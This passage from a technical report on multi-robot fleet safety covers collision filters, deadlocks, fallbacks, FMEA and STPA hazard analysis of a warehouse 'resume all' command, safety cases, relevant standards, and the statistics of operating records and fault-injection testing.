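Splitting a safety limit equally between two robots works only if both keep to their half. Suppose robot 17 and a visiting contractor's robot are 3 metres apart, and the rule lets them close that distance at no more than 2 metres a second. Robot 17 limits itself to 1 metre a second, but the visitor has no filter and approaches at 2. Together they close at 3 metres a second, which breaks the rule.

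Paine and colleagues therefore make each vessel allow for the worst its neighbours could do. In the same example, if the visitor's top speed is 2 metres a second, robot 17 must stand still when the visitor is 3 metres away. At 2 metres, it must back away at 1 metre a second. If the visitor keeps coming, robot 17 eventually has to retreat as fast as the visitor advances, so the method requires each vessel to be at least as manoeuvrable as its neighbours. Each vessel also needs its neighbours' positions and upper limits on their speed and turning rate.

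A robot in a warehouse aisle may have no room to retreat. In simulations of 30 robots by Kim and colleagues, only about 1% of the robots reached their goals when a filter treated every neighbour as a worst-case obstacle, and many froze. A warehouse could make this worst-case assumption only for people and visiting machines, and have its own robots share responsibility for avoiding each other.

### Robots that block one another

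A robot may be able to satisfy the safety rule for each neighbour separately but have no command that satisfies all the rules at once. For example, if a robot is in a narrow aisle with one robot approaching from the front and another from behind, one rule may require it to reverse and the other to drive forward. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, safety can be lost only after some robot involved has had such a conflict. An operator could log these conflicts as warnings before any collision happens.

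In the barrier-function study, Kim and colleagues measured how often such conflicts arose among 30 simulated robots in an area 11 metres square. When each pair split its duty equally, a robot had no permitted command 3.48% of the time, or 13.47% for robots that steered like cars and could not reverse. Giving more of the duty to the robots that could manoeuvre more easily reduced these figures to 1.92% and 6.62%. In the remaining conflicts, robots still braked without a safety guarantee.

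With the recovery filter in the later study, each robot computes its intended command and a braking manoeuvre that its wheels and steering can perform. The filter blends the two, using as much of the intended command as possible while ensuring that every nearby pair could still brake to a halt without coming too close. If no blend works, the robots brake. The guarantee holds as long as each pair can stop safely when the two robots first come within range of each other.

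Robots linked by a chain of nearby neighbours must all use the same blend. When each robot chose its own, decisions that had passed each robot's check failed in combination in 26 of 50 runs with 30 robots, because each robot had assumed that its neighbour would use the same blend. Neighbours must therefore agree on the blend at every control step, which requires working communication between them. A robot that loses contact would need a simpler fallback.

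The table gives results for 30 robots. An arrival means a robot reached its goal within 50 seconds. A breach means two robots came closer than their required distance, though they may not have touched.

| Safeguard | Robots that arrived | Runs with at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter alone | 90.2% | 86% |
| Barrier filter with recovery filter | 85.6% | 0% |
| Same, but assuming that all robots brake alike | 75.8% | 28% |
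| Neighbours treated as worst-case obstacles | 6.7% | 100% |

The recovery filter reduced arrivals by 4.6 percentage points, or between one and two robots in a team of 30. That seems a small loss for removing every breach in the simulation. Assuming that all robots brake alike led to more breaches and fewer arrivals, which is a concern for warehouses where loaded and empty robots share an aisle. The figures for worst-case filtering are less certain, since the earlier study found far fewer breaches with a similar filter.

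A filter does not always reduce throughput. In the earlier study, 89.6% of robots arrived with the barrier filter, compared with 87.1% without a filter, and breaches fell from about 60 per run to about five.

Even a filter that prevents every collision can leave robots stuck. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *safety*, which means that something bad never happens, from *liveness*, which means that something good eventually does. A team that never moves satisfies every rule against collisions. The survey lists guaranteeing both together as an open problem. In a warehouse, robots can wait for the fleet manager or a technician to clear the jam, but drones in the air can wait only as long as their batteries last.

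### When the fallback is the hazard

Simplex relies on a baseline controller to bring the robot to a safe state. For a drone over water or a taxi in a traffic lane, an immediate landing or stop may not be safe. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, uses the 2023 drone loss in Melbourne to argue for better safeguards of this kind. It says hundreds of drones attempted emergency landings in a river after a technical glitch.

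The ATSB's later findings, described above, suggest instead that the wind was too strong for the drones' motors. Once the wind was carrying them away, no baseline controller could have saved them, wherever it chose to land. A decision module would have had to act while the drones were still above the launch site, for example by having the baseline controller land any drone whose motors were close to full power.

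The right fallback can also change during a trip, for instance when a taxi that could have pulled over loses its position data. A humanoid should crouch or hold a stable stance before its motors lose power. Designers therefore need to specify a fallback for each situation and the last moment at which the robot can begin it.

### Robots carrying one load

When two robots carry a load together, a protective stop on one can endanger the other. Nguyen and colleagues propose testing for this kind of dependence by removing one robot and checking whether the other can still complete its own part. The remaining robot can do so if the two were working at separate stations, but not if they were humanoids carrying a vehicle cockpit together.

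A humanoid stays upright only while its *zero-moment point*, roughly the point where the ground's support acts, lies within the area covered by its feet. A horizontal pull *F* at height *z* shifts this point by about *Fz*/(*mg*), where *m* is the robot's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose two 60-kilogram humanoids carry a crate at a height of 1 metre and walk at half a metre a second. The rear robot stops abruptly, but the front one keeps walking for 0.1 seconds and moves 5 centimetres farther. If their arms and the crate together act like a spring of stiffness 2,000 newtons per metre, the pull reaches 100 newtons and the zero-moment point shifts by 17 centimetres. That could put it beyond the edge of a robot's foot, and the robot would fall unless it stepped to catch itself.

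Softer arms would reduce the shift, to only about 4 centimetres with a quarter of the stiffness. The robots could also use the force in their arms as a stop signal, since a sudden pull reaches the partner even when the radio link is down. For messages between partners, Nguyen and colleagues say that freshness and the longest delays matter more than average capacity. They suggest sending only what the partner needs, such as upcoming footsteps and points of contact.

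The pair also needs a joint fallback: both robots slow down at a rate the less stable one can follow, then set the load down. Slowing gently conflicts with stopping quickly for a person, so the pair should walk slowly enough that even a gentle stop is short. From 0.5 m/s, decelerating at 0.5 m/s² takes 25 cm, plus the distance covered before the robots react. The robots also have to include the load in their obstacle checks, because it extends beyond their bodies and may block their sensors.

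Ordinary collision filters also need changing for two robots that carry a load together. A rule that keeps robots 1 metre apart would push the pair away from each other, so they need both a minimum and a maximum distance. The team tests described above used separate robots, so they don't show that the same filters would be safe for robots holding one load.

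## Hazard analysis and the safety case for the whole team

*Hazard analysis* is the search for dangers in a system before it goes into use. A search that considers only broken parts would probably miss the danger of a collision filter that works exactly as its designers intended but pushes apart two humanoids carrying one load.

### Looking for parts that fail

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail and work out how each failure affects the rest. Winfield and Nembrini's study of six robot faults, described earlier, is an FMEA. It covers only faults in individual robots because their swarm has no shared components. A warehouse has several, so its FMEA needs to cover those too.

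| Part | Failure | Effect on one robot | Effect on the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 17's drive motor | Stops turning | Stands still in the aisle | Others go round it or queue |
| Robot 17's scanner | Misses a person | Does not brake | None |
| East access point | Loses power | Stops after its timeout | All robots in the east half stop |
| Fleet manager | Stops sending orders | Stops after its timeout | All 50 robots stop |

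Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits random hardware failures. Design errors need a separate analysis, which Winfield and Nembrini consider much harder for a whole swarm than for a single robot. They say that no formal method exists for finding hazards, so engineers typically rely on "extreme brainstorming".

### Looking for unsafe commands

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, gives the brainstorming more structure. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods were meant to predict accidents caused by isolated component failures, while STPA also covers unsafe interactions between components that work correctly.

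Analysts first state which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then diagram the system's controllers, the processes these control, and the feedback the controllers receive. For each command, or *control action*, they look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four possibilities: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it and causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration. At this stage the analysts assume a worst-case environment and ignore existing safeguards.

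Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe command and write requirements to prevent it. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) points out that the search for causes covers more than faults. A controller that is working correctly can still issue an unsafe command if it has the wrong information.

### The "resume all" command

Suppose a network outage has stopped all 50 robots in a warehouse. When the network returns, the supervisor presses "resume all". The fleet manager then gives every robot permission to drive and keeps renewing that permission until the supervisor withdraws it. The three relevant hazards are that a robot moves while someone is touching it or standing in its way, that two robots get close enough to collide, and that a stopped robot blocks an escape route.

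In the control structure, the supervisor commands the fleet manager, the fleet manager commands the robots, and each robot's software commands its wheels. Positions and status reports come back the same way. Drawing this structure already shows that the technicians on the floor have no way to tell the fleet manager where they are working.

The table applies STPA's questions to the command. It splits timing and duration into the finer types in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) and lists choosing the wrong robots as a separate case.

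| What goes wrong | Example | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A robot blocks a fire exit while the supervisor is still looking for the cause of the outage | The supervisor must be able to move one robot without restarting the rest |
| Given when unsafe | A technician has a hand under robot 17 to free a wheel | Anyone working on a robot must be able to lock it, and only a release at the robot may unlock it |
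| Given too early | Six robots have not yet reported, and the fleet manager routes others through the places where they stand | The fleet manager must keep an aisle closed until it has accounted for every robot that could be there |
| Given too late | After 20 minutes, people have started walking in the robot lanes | After a long stop, robots must sound a warning and wait 10 seconds before they move |
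| Given to the wrong robots | The supervisor means the east half but has selected the whole building | The screen must show the number and area of the selected robots, and the supervisor must confirm both |
| Applied too long | Permission is still in force when someone enters the robot area through a gate | The gate must stay locked from the outside until every robot in the area has stopped |
| Stopped too soon | The network fails again when robots have just driven into the junctions | A robot may start only a stretch that it can finish without contact and that ends clear of exits and junctions |

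The accident involving the technician's hand is the clearest example of what FMEA would miss. The button, the server, the network and robot 17 all work, and the robot correctly reports that it is ready. Its scanner covers the area ahead but not the space under its chassis, so it does not detect the hand. An FMEA of the same function would list failures such as a stuck button or a lost message, but none of these failures describes this accident.

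Requirements can also conflict, which analysts discover only by comparing them. A robot that finishes its stretch while out of contact can't report that it has stopped, so the gate might stay locked indefinitely. A time limit solves this. If a stretch is at most 20 metres long, a robot needs 11 seconds to cover it from a standing start. The robot could brake wherever it is after 15 seconds, in case an obstacle has held it up, and the gate could then open 16 seconds after the fleet manager last gave permission. The drawback is that a robot might occasionally stop in a junction.

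STPA is a sensible starting point for a team with a shared controller, because many of the incidents described earlier involved valid commands in the wrong situation. At Docklands, for instance, the pilot's first hold order went to no drones. But STPA gives no probabilities, so the operator still needs FMEA and failure data to decide how much a backup server is worth.

### A comparison of distributed and hybrid control

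In *Distributed vs. Hybrid Control Architecture Using STPA and AHP*, Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues (2021) used STPA to compare two ways of controlling 11 mobile robots that carry toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals around a laboratory. In the distributed design, the robots coordinate as equals. In the hybrid design, a central robot gives the others general orders, and they navigate by themselves.

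| Result | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous scenarios found | 13 | 15 |
| Of these, high severity | 10 | 4 |
| Final score from expert judgements | 0.162 | 0.588 |

Bensaci and colleagues conclude that the hybrid design is safer, but their lists of scenarios give only weak support for this. Nine scenarios are essentially the same in both designs. The hybrid list adds six about the central robot, such as a false, late or missing order, but it omits four from the distributed list, including a robot that doesn't stop for an obstacle in front of it and one that stops too late. Robots in the hybrid design also control their own wheels, so they could fail in the same ways. With these four included, the hybrid design would have 19 scenarios.

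The severity ratings are hard to check because the paper gives only totals. At least six of the nine scenarios common to both designs must be rated high in the distributed design, since at most four of its ten high ratings can come from other scenarios, but at most four of the nine can be rated high in the hybrid design. So at least two scenarios with practically the same description got a lower rating under hybrid control. That may be justified, for example if the central robot would notice the problem, but the paper doesn't explain it. STPA can't determine whether the lower ratings are justified because, as Bensaci and colleagues acknowledge, it is a qualitative method.

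The final score comes from the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), a way to turn expert judgements into numbers. Experts compare criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (absolute dominance), and a calculation turns their answers into a weight for each criterion. They then compare the two designs in the same way under each criterion, which gives each design a rating. A design's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

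The published weights add up to 0.75 instead of 1, apparently because someone divided by eight rather than six, the number of criteria. The corrected scores would be about 0.78 for the hybrid design and 0.22 for the distributed design, in the same ratio as before. About half the weight is on a single criterion, achieving the overall goal. If all six criteria counted equally, the hybrid design would still win, by 0.60 to 0.40. The distributed design did better on two criteria, flexibility and adaptation to change. For it to win, those two would need nearly half the total weight, but the experts gave them 8% combined.

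The ranking therefore changes fairly little when the weights change, but it depends heavily on how the experts rated the designs. For example, they put hybrid control ahead on communication by 9 to 1. Safety is not one of the criteria, because Bensaci and colleagues consider it implicit in the others, and the 28 scenarios don't enter the score. The result is better evidence of which design the experts expected to work well than of which would hurt fewer people. The six scenarios about the central robot are still a useful checklist for anyone with a fleet manager.

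### A safety case for the warehouse

Requirements like these become part of the warehouse's safety case. Its top claim would be that the robots pose no unacceptable risk to people, even during an outage, and three kinds of claim would support it.

- Each robot stops for a person in its path, whatever orders it has. The evidence would include braking tests with the heaviest load.
- The fleet manager never gives an order that breaks the rules for aisles, walkways and restarts. The evidence would include the STPA results and tests of the program that checks each plan.
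- No single cause makes more than three robots dangerous at the same time. A robot counts as dangerous if it could injure someone or is blocking an escape route, and its own safeguards don't prevent this.

The limit of three dangerous robots at once needs a reason. Suppose three technicians are always on the floor and each can secure a robot within two minutes. They could then secure three dangerous robots within two minutes, but a fourth would have to wait. A site with one technician should set the limit at one.

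To support the claim about single causes, the operator has to list everything the team shares and work out how many robots each cause could make dangerous.

| Single cause | Robots affected | What limits the danger | Dangerous at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor restarts the wrong area | 50 | Restart in groups of three, with a pause to check each group | Up to 3 |
| Map origin is 2 metres off | 50 | Each robot senses a magnetic strip beside the walkway and stops | 0 |
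| Network fails | 50 | Robots finish their stretch clear of exits | 0 |
| New camera software misses people | 50 | The laser scanner brakes without using that software | 0 |
| Scanners all have the same firmware fault | 50 | Nothing | Up to 50 |

The claim fails in the last row, but the operator can't leave that row out. A pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts motor power would help, but only at low speed. A robot with 5 centimetres of padding and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared can stop within the padding from at most about 0.45 metres a second. The operator could limit robots to that speed near people, or fit half the fleet with a different scanner and accept a limit of 25 for this cause.

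### Why fifty sound cases are not enough

Good safety cases for every robot do not show that the fleet is safe. Suppose a fleet has 50 robots, and each robot's case shows that it becomes dangerous with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ in any hour. The chance that at least one robot does so is then at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, whatever the robots share. But the cases give almost no information about the chance of ten becoming dangerous in the same hour, because they would be correct whether the robots were independent or not. If the robots are independent, that chance is at most about 10⁻⁵⁰. If they form five groups of ten, and the robots in a group always become dangerous together, it can be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁶, or about once in 23 years.

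Safety cases for individual robots can also rely on the same help. Each may assume that a technician will reach a stopped robot within five minutes. If 50 robots stop at once, technicians can't reach them all in that time, so the cases can't all hold together even though each is sound on its own.

Some hazards arise only when robots work as a team. Two robots may each stop in a permitted place and together block a passage that either one alone would have left open. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* likewise points out that a collection of safe software agents is not necessarily safe. The team's safety case therefore has to include the single-robot cases, check their assumptions against each other, and add claims about numbers of robots.

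### Assurance guidance for swarms

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to published guidance on building a safety case for a whole robot team. It adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components, to robot swarms. The process has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, specifying data, designing the swarm's behaviour, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces part of a structured argument, and the parts together make up the safety case.

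Their example is a public cloakroom in which robots store and fetch jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Many of the requirements apply to the swarm as a whole, which is what a single-robot case lacks:

- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving.
- Fewer than five robots may request help from trained staff at the same time.
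- Each trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots.
- In 1,000 seconds of fault-free operation, the robots together may come within 2 metres of a person fewer than ten times.

A fleet of 50 could have at most four stationary robots and at most four open requests, and would need at least three trained people. Further requirements limit how much performance may drop when some robots are faulty. For example, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10% when half the swarm has motor faults.

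The guidance would need an addition for a team with a shared controller, because its requirements for communication faults assume that 10% of the robots lose contact. In the warehouse, a network failure would cut off all 50 robots, and the team would exceed the limit on stationary robots within seconds. The operator would have to write a separate requirement for that case, covering where the robots may stop and how soon they must be out of the way.

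The evidence behind the example is modest. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked them in a simulation of a laboratory area 4 metres square. They left out the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots their location, which would be difficult to meet with thousands of guests. They also say that a full worked example is still to come. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) takes its requirements from AERoS for further work on verification, and criticises most earlier formal models of swarms for not using data from actual simulations.

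### What current rules require

The main safety standard for warehouse robots is ISO 3691-4. ISO published the current edition, *Industrial trucks* (2023), on 12 June 2023. It has clauses on detecting people in the robot's path, safety-related parts of the control system, and avoiding automatic restart, which bears on "resume all". A draft revision, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2026), reached the registration stage on 8 April 2026, and its public comment period ran until 9 September.

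Both versions define a driverless truck system as including its control system, which may be on the truck or separate from it, so a fleet manager can fall within the standard. However, the standard does not apply to remotely controlled trucks, so it may not cover a driverless robot that a supervisor occasionally drives from a screen. It also excludes the additional hazards of public zones, public roads, explosive atmospheres, and dangerous loads such as acids. The cloakroom swarm and the chemical laboratory would therefore both need other rules for their most characteristic risks.

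VDA 5050, the common interface between fleet managers and robots, does not fill the gap. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) states that it sets no safety requirements and is not a safety standard. Its use is voluntary. It lists deadlock resolution as a function of the fleet manager but does not specify the method, nor does it divide responsibility for safety among the operator, the integrator, the robot makers and the supplier of the fleet manager. In a mixed fleet, each maker may have a safety case for its own robots while nobody has one for the whole team, unless a contract assigns that job.

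Some details of VDA 5050 still matter to the safety case. Orders travel with "best effort" delivery, so a robot may never receive one. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and continues to the last *released node*, the farthest point on its route that the fleet manager has cleared. This fits the requirement that robots finish a stretch without contact, provided that the last released node is always a place where a robot can safely wait. If the fleet manager releases 60 metres at a time, a robot moving at 2 metres a second could drive for half a minute after the link fails.

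ISO 10218 is the relevant standard for robot arms. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it and similar standards dealt with individual robots and did not cover swarm-level safety. ISO published new editions of both parts of the standard in 2025. Part 2 covers industrial robot applications and cells, so a cell with several arms falls under it as one installation. A fleet of driverless trucks still falls under ISO 3691-4.

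In the European Union, the law behind these standards is changing. According to ISO, the final draft of the 2023 truck standard says it supports the essential requirements of the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces that directive from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a function that lets a supervisor receive information from the machine and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may stop, start or move the machine remotely only with a direct or indirect view of its movement and working area, and only if its protective devices are working. Someone who restarts 50 robots with one button can hardly have a view of all 50 working areas, so restarting them in small groups would be easier to defend. The requirement applies to each machine individually and sets no limit on how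 many machines one person may supervise.

In the United States, the drone rule Part 107, which took effect in August 2016, forbids one person to act as remote pilot of more than one small drone at a time. The aviation regulator, the FAA, can waive this limit, and a light show with one pilot and hundreds of drones needs such a waiver. The safety of the whole swarm then depends largely on what the operator has to demonstrate to get the waiver.

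## How to test a team that shares a controller

Operators who must show that a fleet is safe often start with its operating record, such as a million robot-hours without an injury. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the danger comes from individual robots or from something they share.

### What hours of operation prove

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. After *T* hours without a dangerous failure, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*T*.

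A thousand robots that each run for 1,000 hours accumulate a million robot-hours. If their faults are independent, the upper bound on their failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per robot-hour. But their shared controller has run for only 1,000 hours, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, or about one failure every two weeks. Adding robots doesn't lower this bound. To support the rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour assumed earlier for the warehouse's controller, the controller would have to run for 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years, without failing. Thirty warehouses with the same fleet manager could accumulate those hours in six weeks, provided that nothing they share, such as a software update, can make them all fail together.

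*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run in which 96 robots practised handling tasks for just under seven hours, using a learned model on shared cloud servers. They accumulated 660 robot-hours, and no recorded fault stopped the whole fleet. But the cloud service itself ran for only seven hours, so the run can rule out only fleet-wide failure rates higher than about one every 2.3 hours.

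Some causes of faults affect several robots but not the whole fleet. The researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 of the 96 robots. When they counted faults that began within two minutes of each other as one event, there were 19 events. Robots 44 to 47 stopped at almost the same time because host memory ran out, which suggests that they shared a computer.

A correction from survey statistics shows how much such links weaken the evidence. Let *r* be the correlation between any two robots' failures in the same hour. For rare failures, this is roughly the chance that a second robot fails in an hour in which the first one does. Then *n* robots provide about as much information as

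*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 1,000 robots and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 20 robots. Even 10,000 robots would count as only 20, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation | Independent robots that 1,000 robots are worth | Upper bound after 1,000 failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 0.001 | 500 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 91 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
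| 0.05 | 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

The last row matches the controller's own bound, because robots that always fail together provide no more evidence than one robot. The rows in between are approximate, because the formula describes the precision of an average, not a run of zero failures. A failure-free record contains no information about *r*, so the operator has to estimate *r* from what the robots share and from smaller faults, such as the clusters in the 96-robot run.

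### What the log has to record

Even a long record can mislead if the log leaves out what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. A coarse log would show only four failures. They prove that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still get a dangerously optimistic estimate. In the warehouse, a log like this would not distinguish four unnecessary stops from four failures to detect a person.

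The log also has to preserve what the sensors recorded before each stop. A robot that brakes and hits nobody may have prevented an accident or braked for a shadow, and an engineer needs those recordings to reconstruct what would have happened if it had kept moving. Decisions made a tenth of a second apart are not independent evidence, so the 50 decisions a robot makes during the 5 seconds it takes to pass a technician should count as one encounter.

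A software change weakens the record further. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry evidence over from the old version to the new one, but these require extra assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement. If a fleet manager gets a new version every month, the latest version may never accumulate more than about 700 operating hours at one site.

### A fault-injection campaign for the warehouse

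Fault injection lets testers gather evidence about rare failures by causing them deliberately. Zhou and colleagues note in their study of messages between software agents that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a working system.

Fault-injection software should sit between the fleet manager and the robots, so that the tests run the same programs as normal use. *A Formal Framework for Predicting Distributed System Performance under Faults* (2026) uses a similar arrangement in a mathematical model of a computer network. A fault controller receives each message first and may drop, copy, delay or alter it. It can also send different versions to different recipients, crash a machine or split the network. These standard faults make up roughly half of the test campaign below. The others, such as a shifted map origin, arise from how robot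 fleets work.

| Fault | Injection | Expected response | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Kill the fleet manager and its standby at the busiest hour | Robots finish their stretches and stop | Time until the last robot stands still (at most 16 seconds); robots in exits or junctions (none) |
| Freeze | Suspend the main planner for 20 seconds, then let it resume | The standby takes over, and robots reject the old planner's orders | Takeover time; old orders obeyed (none) |
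| Delay | Hold back orders for 0.5, 2 and 5 seconds | Robots discard expired orders | Smallest separation between robots |
| Network split | Switch off the east access point for 5 minutes | East robots stop clear of exits; the others stay out of their way | Robots stopped in dangerous places; recovery time |
| Shifted origin | Move the map origin 2 metres east | The start-up check rejects the map | Smallest distance to the walkway |
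| Mixed plan versions | Reverse aisle 4 but withhold the new map from robot 17 | Aisle 4 stays closed | Robots that enter aisle 4 (none) |
| One false position report | Have robot 17 stand in aisle 4 and report that it has left | Robot 23 detects it and brakes | Smallest separation; time until the fleet manager raises an alarm |
| Bad update | Give two robots a camera model that misses people, and use dummies | The laser scanner triggers the brakes, and the operator restores the old model | Smallest distance to a dummy; time to rollback |
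| Surge of help requests | Make 40 robots ask for help within a minute | One alert groups the requests, and urgent calls get through | Longest wait for an urgent call; robots stopped in dangerous places |

The operator should write down the acceptable limits before the tests, because it is tempting to accept whatever happened afterwards. Each run with an injected fault also needs a matching run without it. *BT-Agent* (2026) injects faults into the actions of robot software agents and keeps the tasks and settings the same in both runs. Its faults include a position that jumps without warning and a button press that stops short. In some of its tests, the robot's software reports success although the action is incomplete, which can show whether anything else checks the result.

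One safeguard can stop a test before it reaches the next safeguard. If the start-up check rejects the shifted map, no robot moves, and the magnetic strip beside the walkway remains untested. Testers should repeat that run with the start-up check switched off. They also need to measure distances with equipment outside the fleet, such as a camera on a tripod. The robots' logs use the shifted map, so a robot driving on the walkway would be logged as a safe distance away from it.

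The timing of a fault matters as much as the type of fault. In the failover example, a crash was dangerous only in the 0.2 seconds after aisle 4 was reserved and before the standby received the record. If the fleet manager reserves the aisle every 20 seconds, that window covers 1% of the time, and there is a 74% chance that 30 crashes at random moments would all miss it. It is much better to have the reservation trigger the crash.

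*Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2026) describes tools for tests of this kind. Collaborating robots don't behave identically from run to run, so engineers can't plan every test step in advance. The tools instead select steps while the system runs and can combine simple scenarios in sequence or in parallel. For example, a test could wait until two robots head for the same aisle and then cut the network.

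The rule of three also applies to repeated tests. If the warehouse passes one test 30 times in a row, the chance of failing it is below about 10% with 95% confidence. Testing nine faults 30 times each, at 15 minutes per run, takes about 68 hours, which is feasible over a few weeks of night shifts. The first runs should take place at low speed with nobody on the floor.

### From test results to a failure rate

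Passing all nine tests does not yet show how safe the warehouse is. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, make this point about self-driving cars. Coverage of many scenarios shows which situations the testers tried, but not the risk that remains. An estimate of that risk also needs the frequency of each situation in normal use. If fault *i* occurs *fᵢ* times an hour and leads to danger with probability *pᵢ*, then

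rate of dangerous events = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose the warehouse's network splits once a month, or every 720 hours, and 30 injected splits have all ended safely. The rate of dangerous splits is then below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one every ten months. Supporting the same figure from normal operation would take about two and a half years without a dangerous split, while the tests take less than eight hours. The estimate holds only if the injected splits resemble real ones and the operator is right about how often real splits occur. The tests also cover only faults that somebody thought of.

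### Five ways to test

Testing every pair of the nine faults 30 times would take 270 hours on the floor, so most combinations have to be tested in simulation. The methods below differ mainly in how much of the real system they use.

| Method | What is real | Main strength | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Usually the controller's software | Compares designs over thousands of runs | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
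| Search for failing scenarios | Usually the controller's software | Finds rare, harmful combinations | How often they occur, or that none remain |
| Formal verification | Nothing physical; it analyses a mathematical model | Covers every case in the model | Whether the model matches the floor |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The server, the network and perhaps a few robots | Exposes timing problems and overload | How a full physical fleet behaves |
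| Staged deployment | Everything | Meets conditions that nobody planned for | Very rare failures |

### Simulation and the search for failures

The simulation study by Qin and colleagues, described earlier, compared central and federated robots under varied conditions. Its 300 main runs with four robots randomized the robots' starting positions, the order of requests and the timing of failures. In the recovery scenarios, each run had a 30% chance that a motor or other actuator would degrade. Messages took between 50 and 500 milliseconds, so the results can't show how the central design would cope with an outage of several seconds.

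A recording of a real fleet can make a simulation more realistic. *Learning from Fleet Experience* replays the timing of its 96 robots to estimate how much they would have done if every fault had forced the whole fleet to restart. The fleet would have completed 92% as many task attempts with 2-minute restarts and 74% with 10-minute ones. In the real run, which restarted only the affected parts, the robots lost 1.3% of their time to faults. The replay ignores the time needed to repair the failed robot, so full restarts would probably have reduced output further. But the replay measures only output, and a replay that keeps the robots' recorded behaviour can't reveal a new collision.

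Random simulation wastes most of its runs on situations in which nothing unsafe happens. If any one of 50 robots could report a false position, starting at any of 600 seconds and lasting for any of ten durations, there would be 300,000 cases. A search instead uses the result of each run to choose the next, for example by moving towards cases in which robots came closer together.

In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) searched for cases in which one drone's false position makes other drones crash. They simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones under two flocking algorithms, with a position error of 5 or 10 metres and 100 missions per setting. Their better tool found such a case in 28% to 100% of missions, depending on the setting. It succeeded about seven times as often as a random search and took about a fifth of the time. Larger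 swarms were more vulnerable, probably because they were denser.

In one example, a drone with a false position drifted away from the group. A second drone followed to keep the formation together and flew into an obstacle. An investigator who examined only the crashed drone would have found nothing wrong with its sensors.

The search was designed to find the worst error in each mission, so these percentages are not accident rates. The simulations had no wind or sensor noise, and the obstacle was always in the same place. The swarms had no central controller. A fleet manager that used a false position to plan routes for 50 robots could spread the error farther, but it could also check the position against those of other robots.

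A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Yao and colleagues' first tool found no failures under one of the two algorithms, but their second tool, which used a different search method, found failures in an average of 86.5% of missions under the same algorithm.

*Fuzzing*, a simpler kind of search, feeds a program large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, fuzzing needs no exact description of correct behaviour because it looks for signs of trouble such as crashes and timeouts. This makes it better suited to testing a fleet manager's message handling than its routing, which can send two robots into one aisle without the program crashing. Fuzzing would miss that error unless testers added a rule to detect it.

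Finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a fleet much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of those would help less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. Testers with limited time should therefore rank the failures they find by how often the conditions that trigger them occur on the floor and by how many robots each failure affects.

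### Why verification gets harder with every robot

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a model of a system can never reach a dangerous state. Unlike testing, it covers every case in the model, but the number of cases grows extremely fast with the size of the team.

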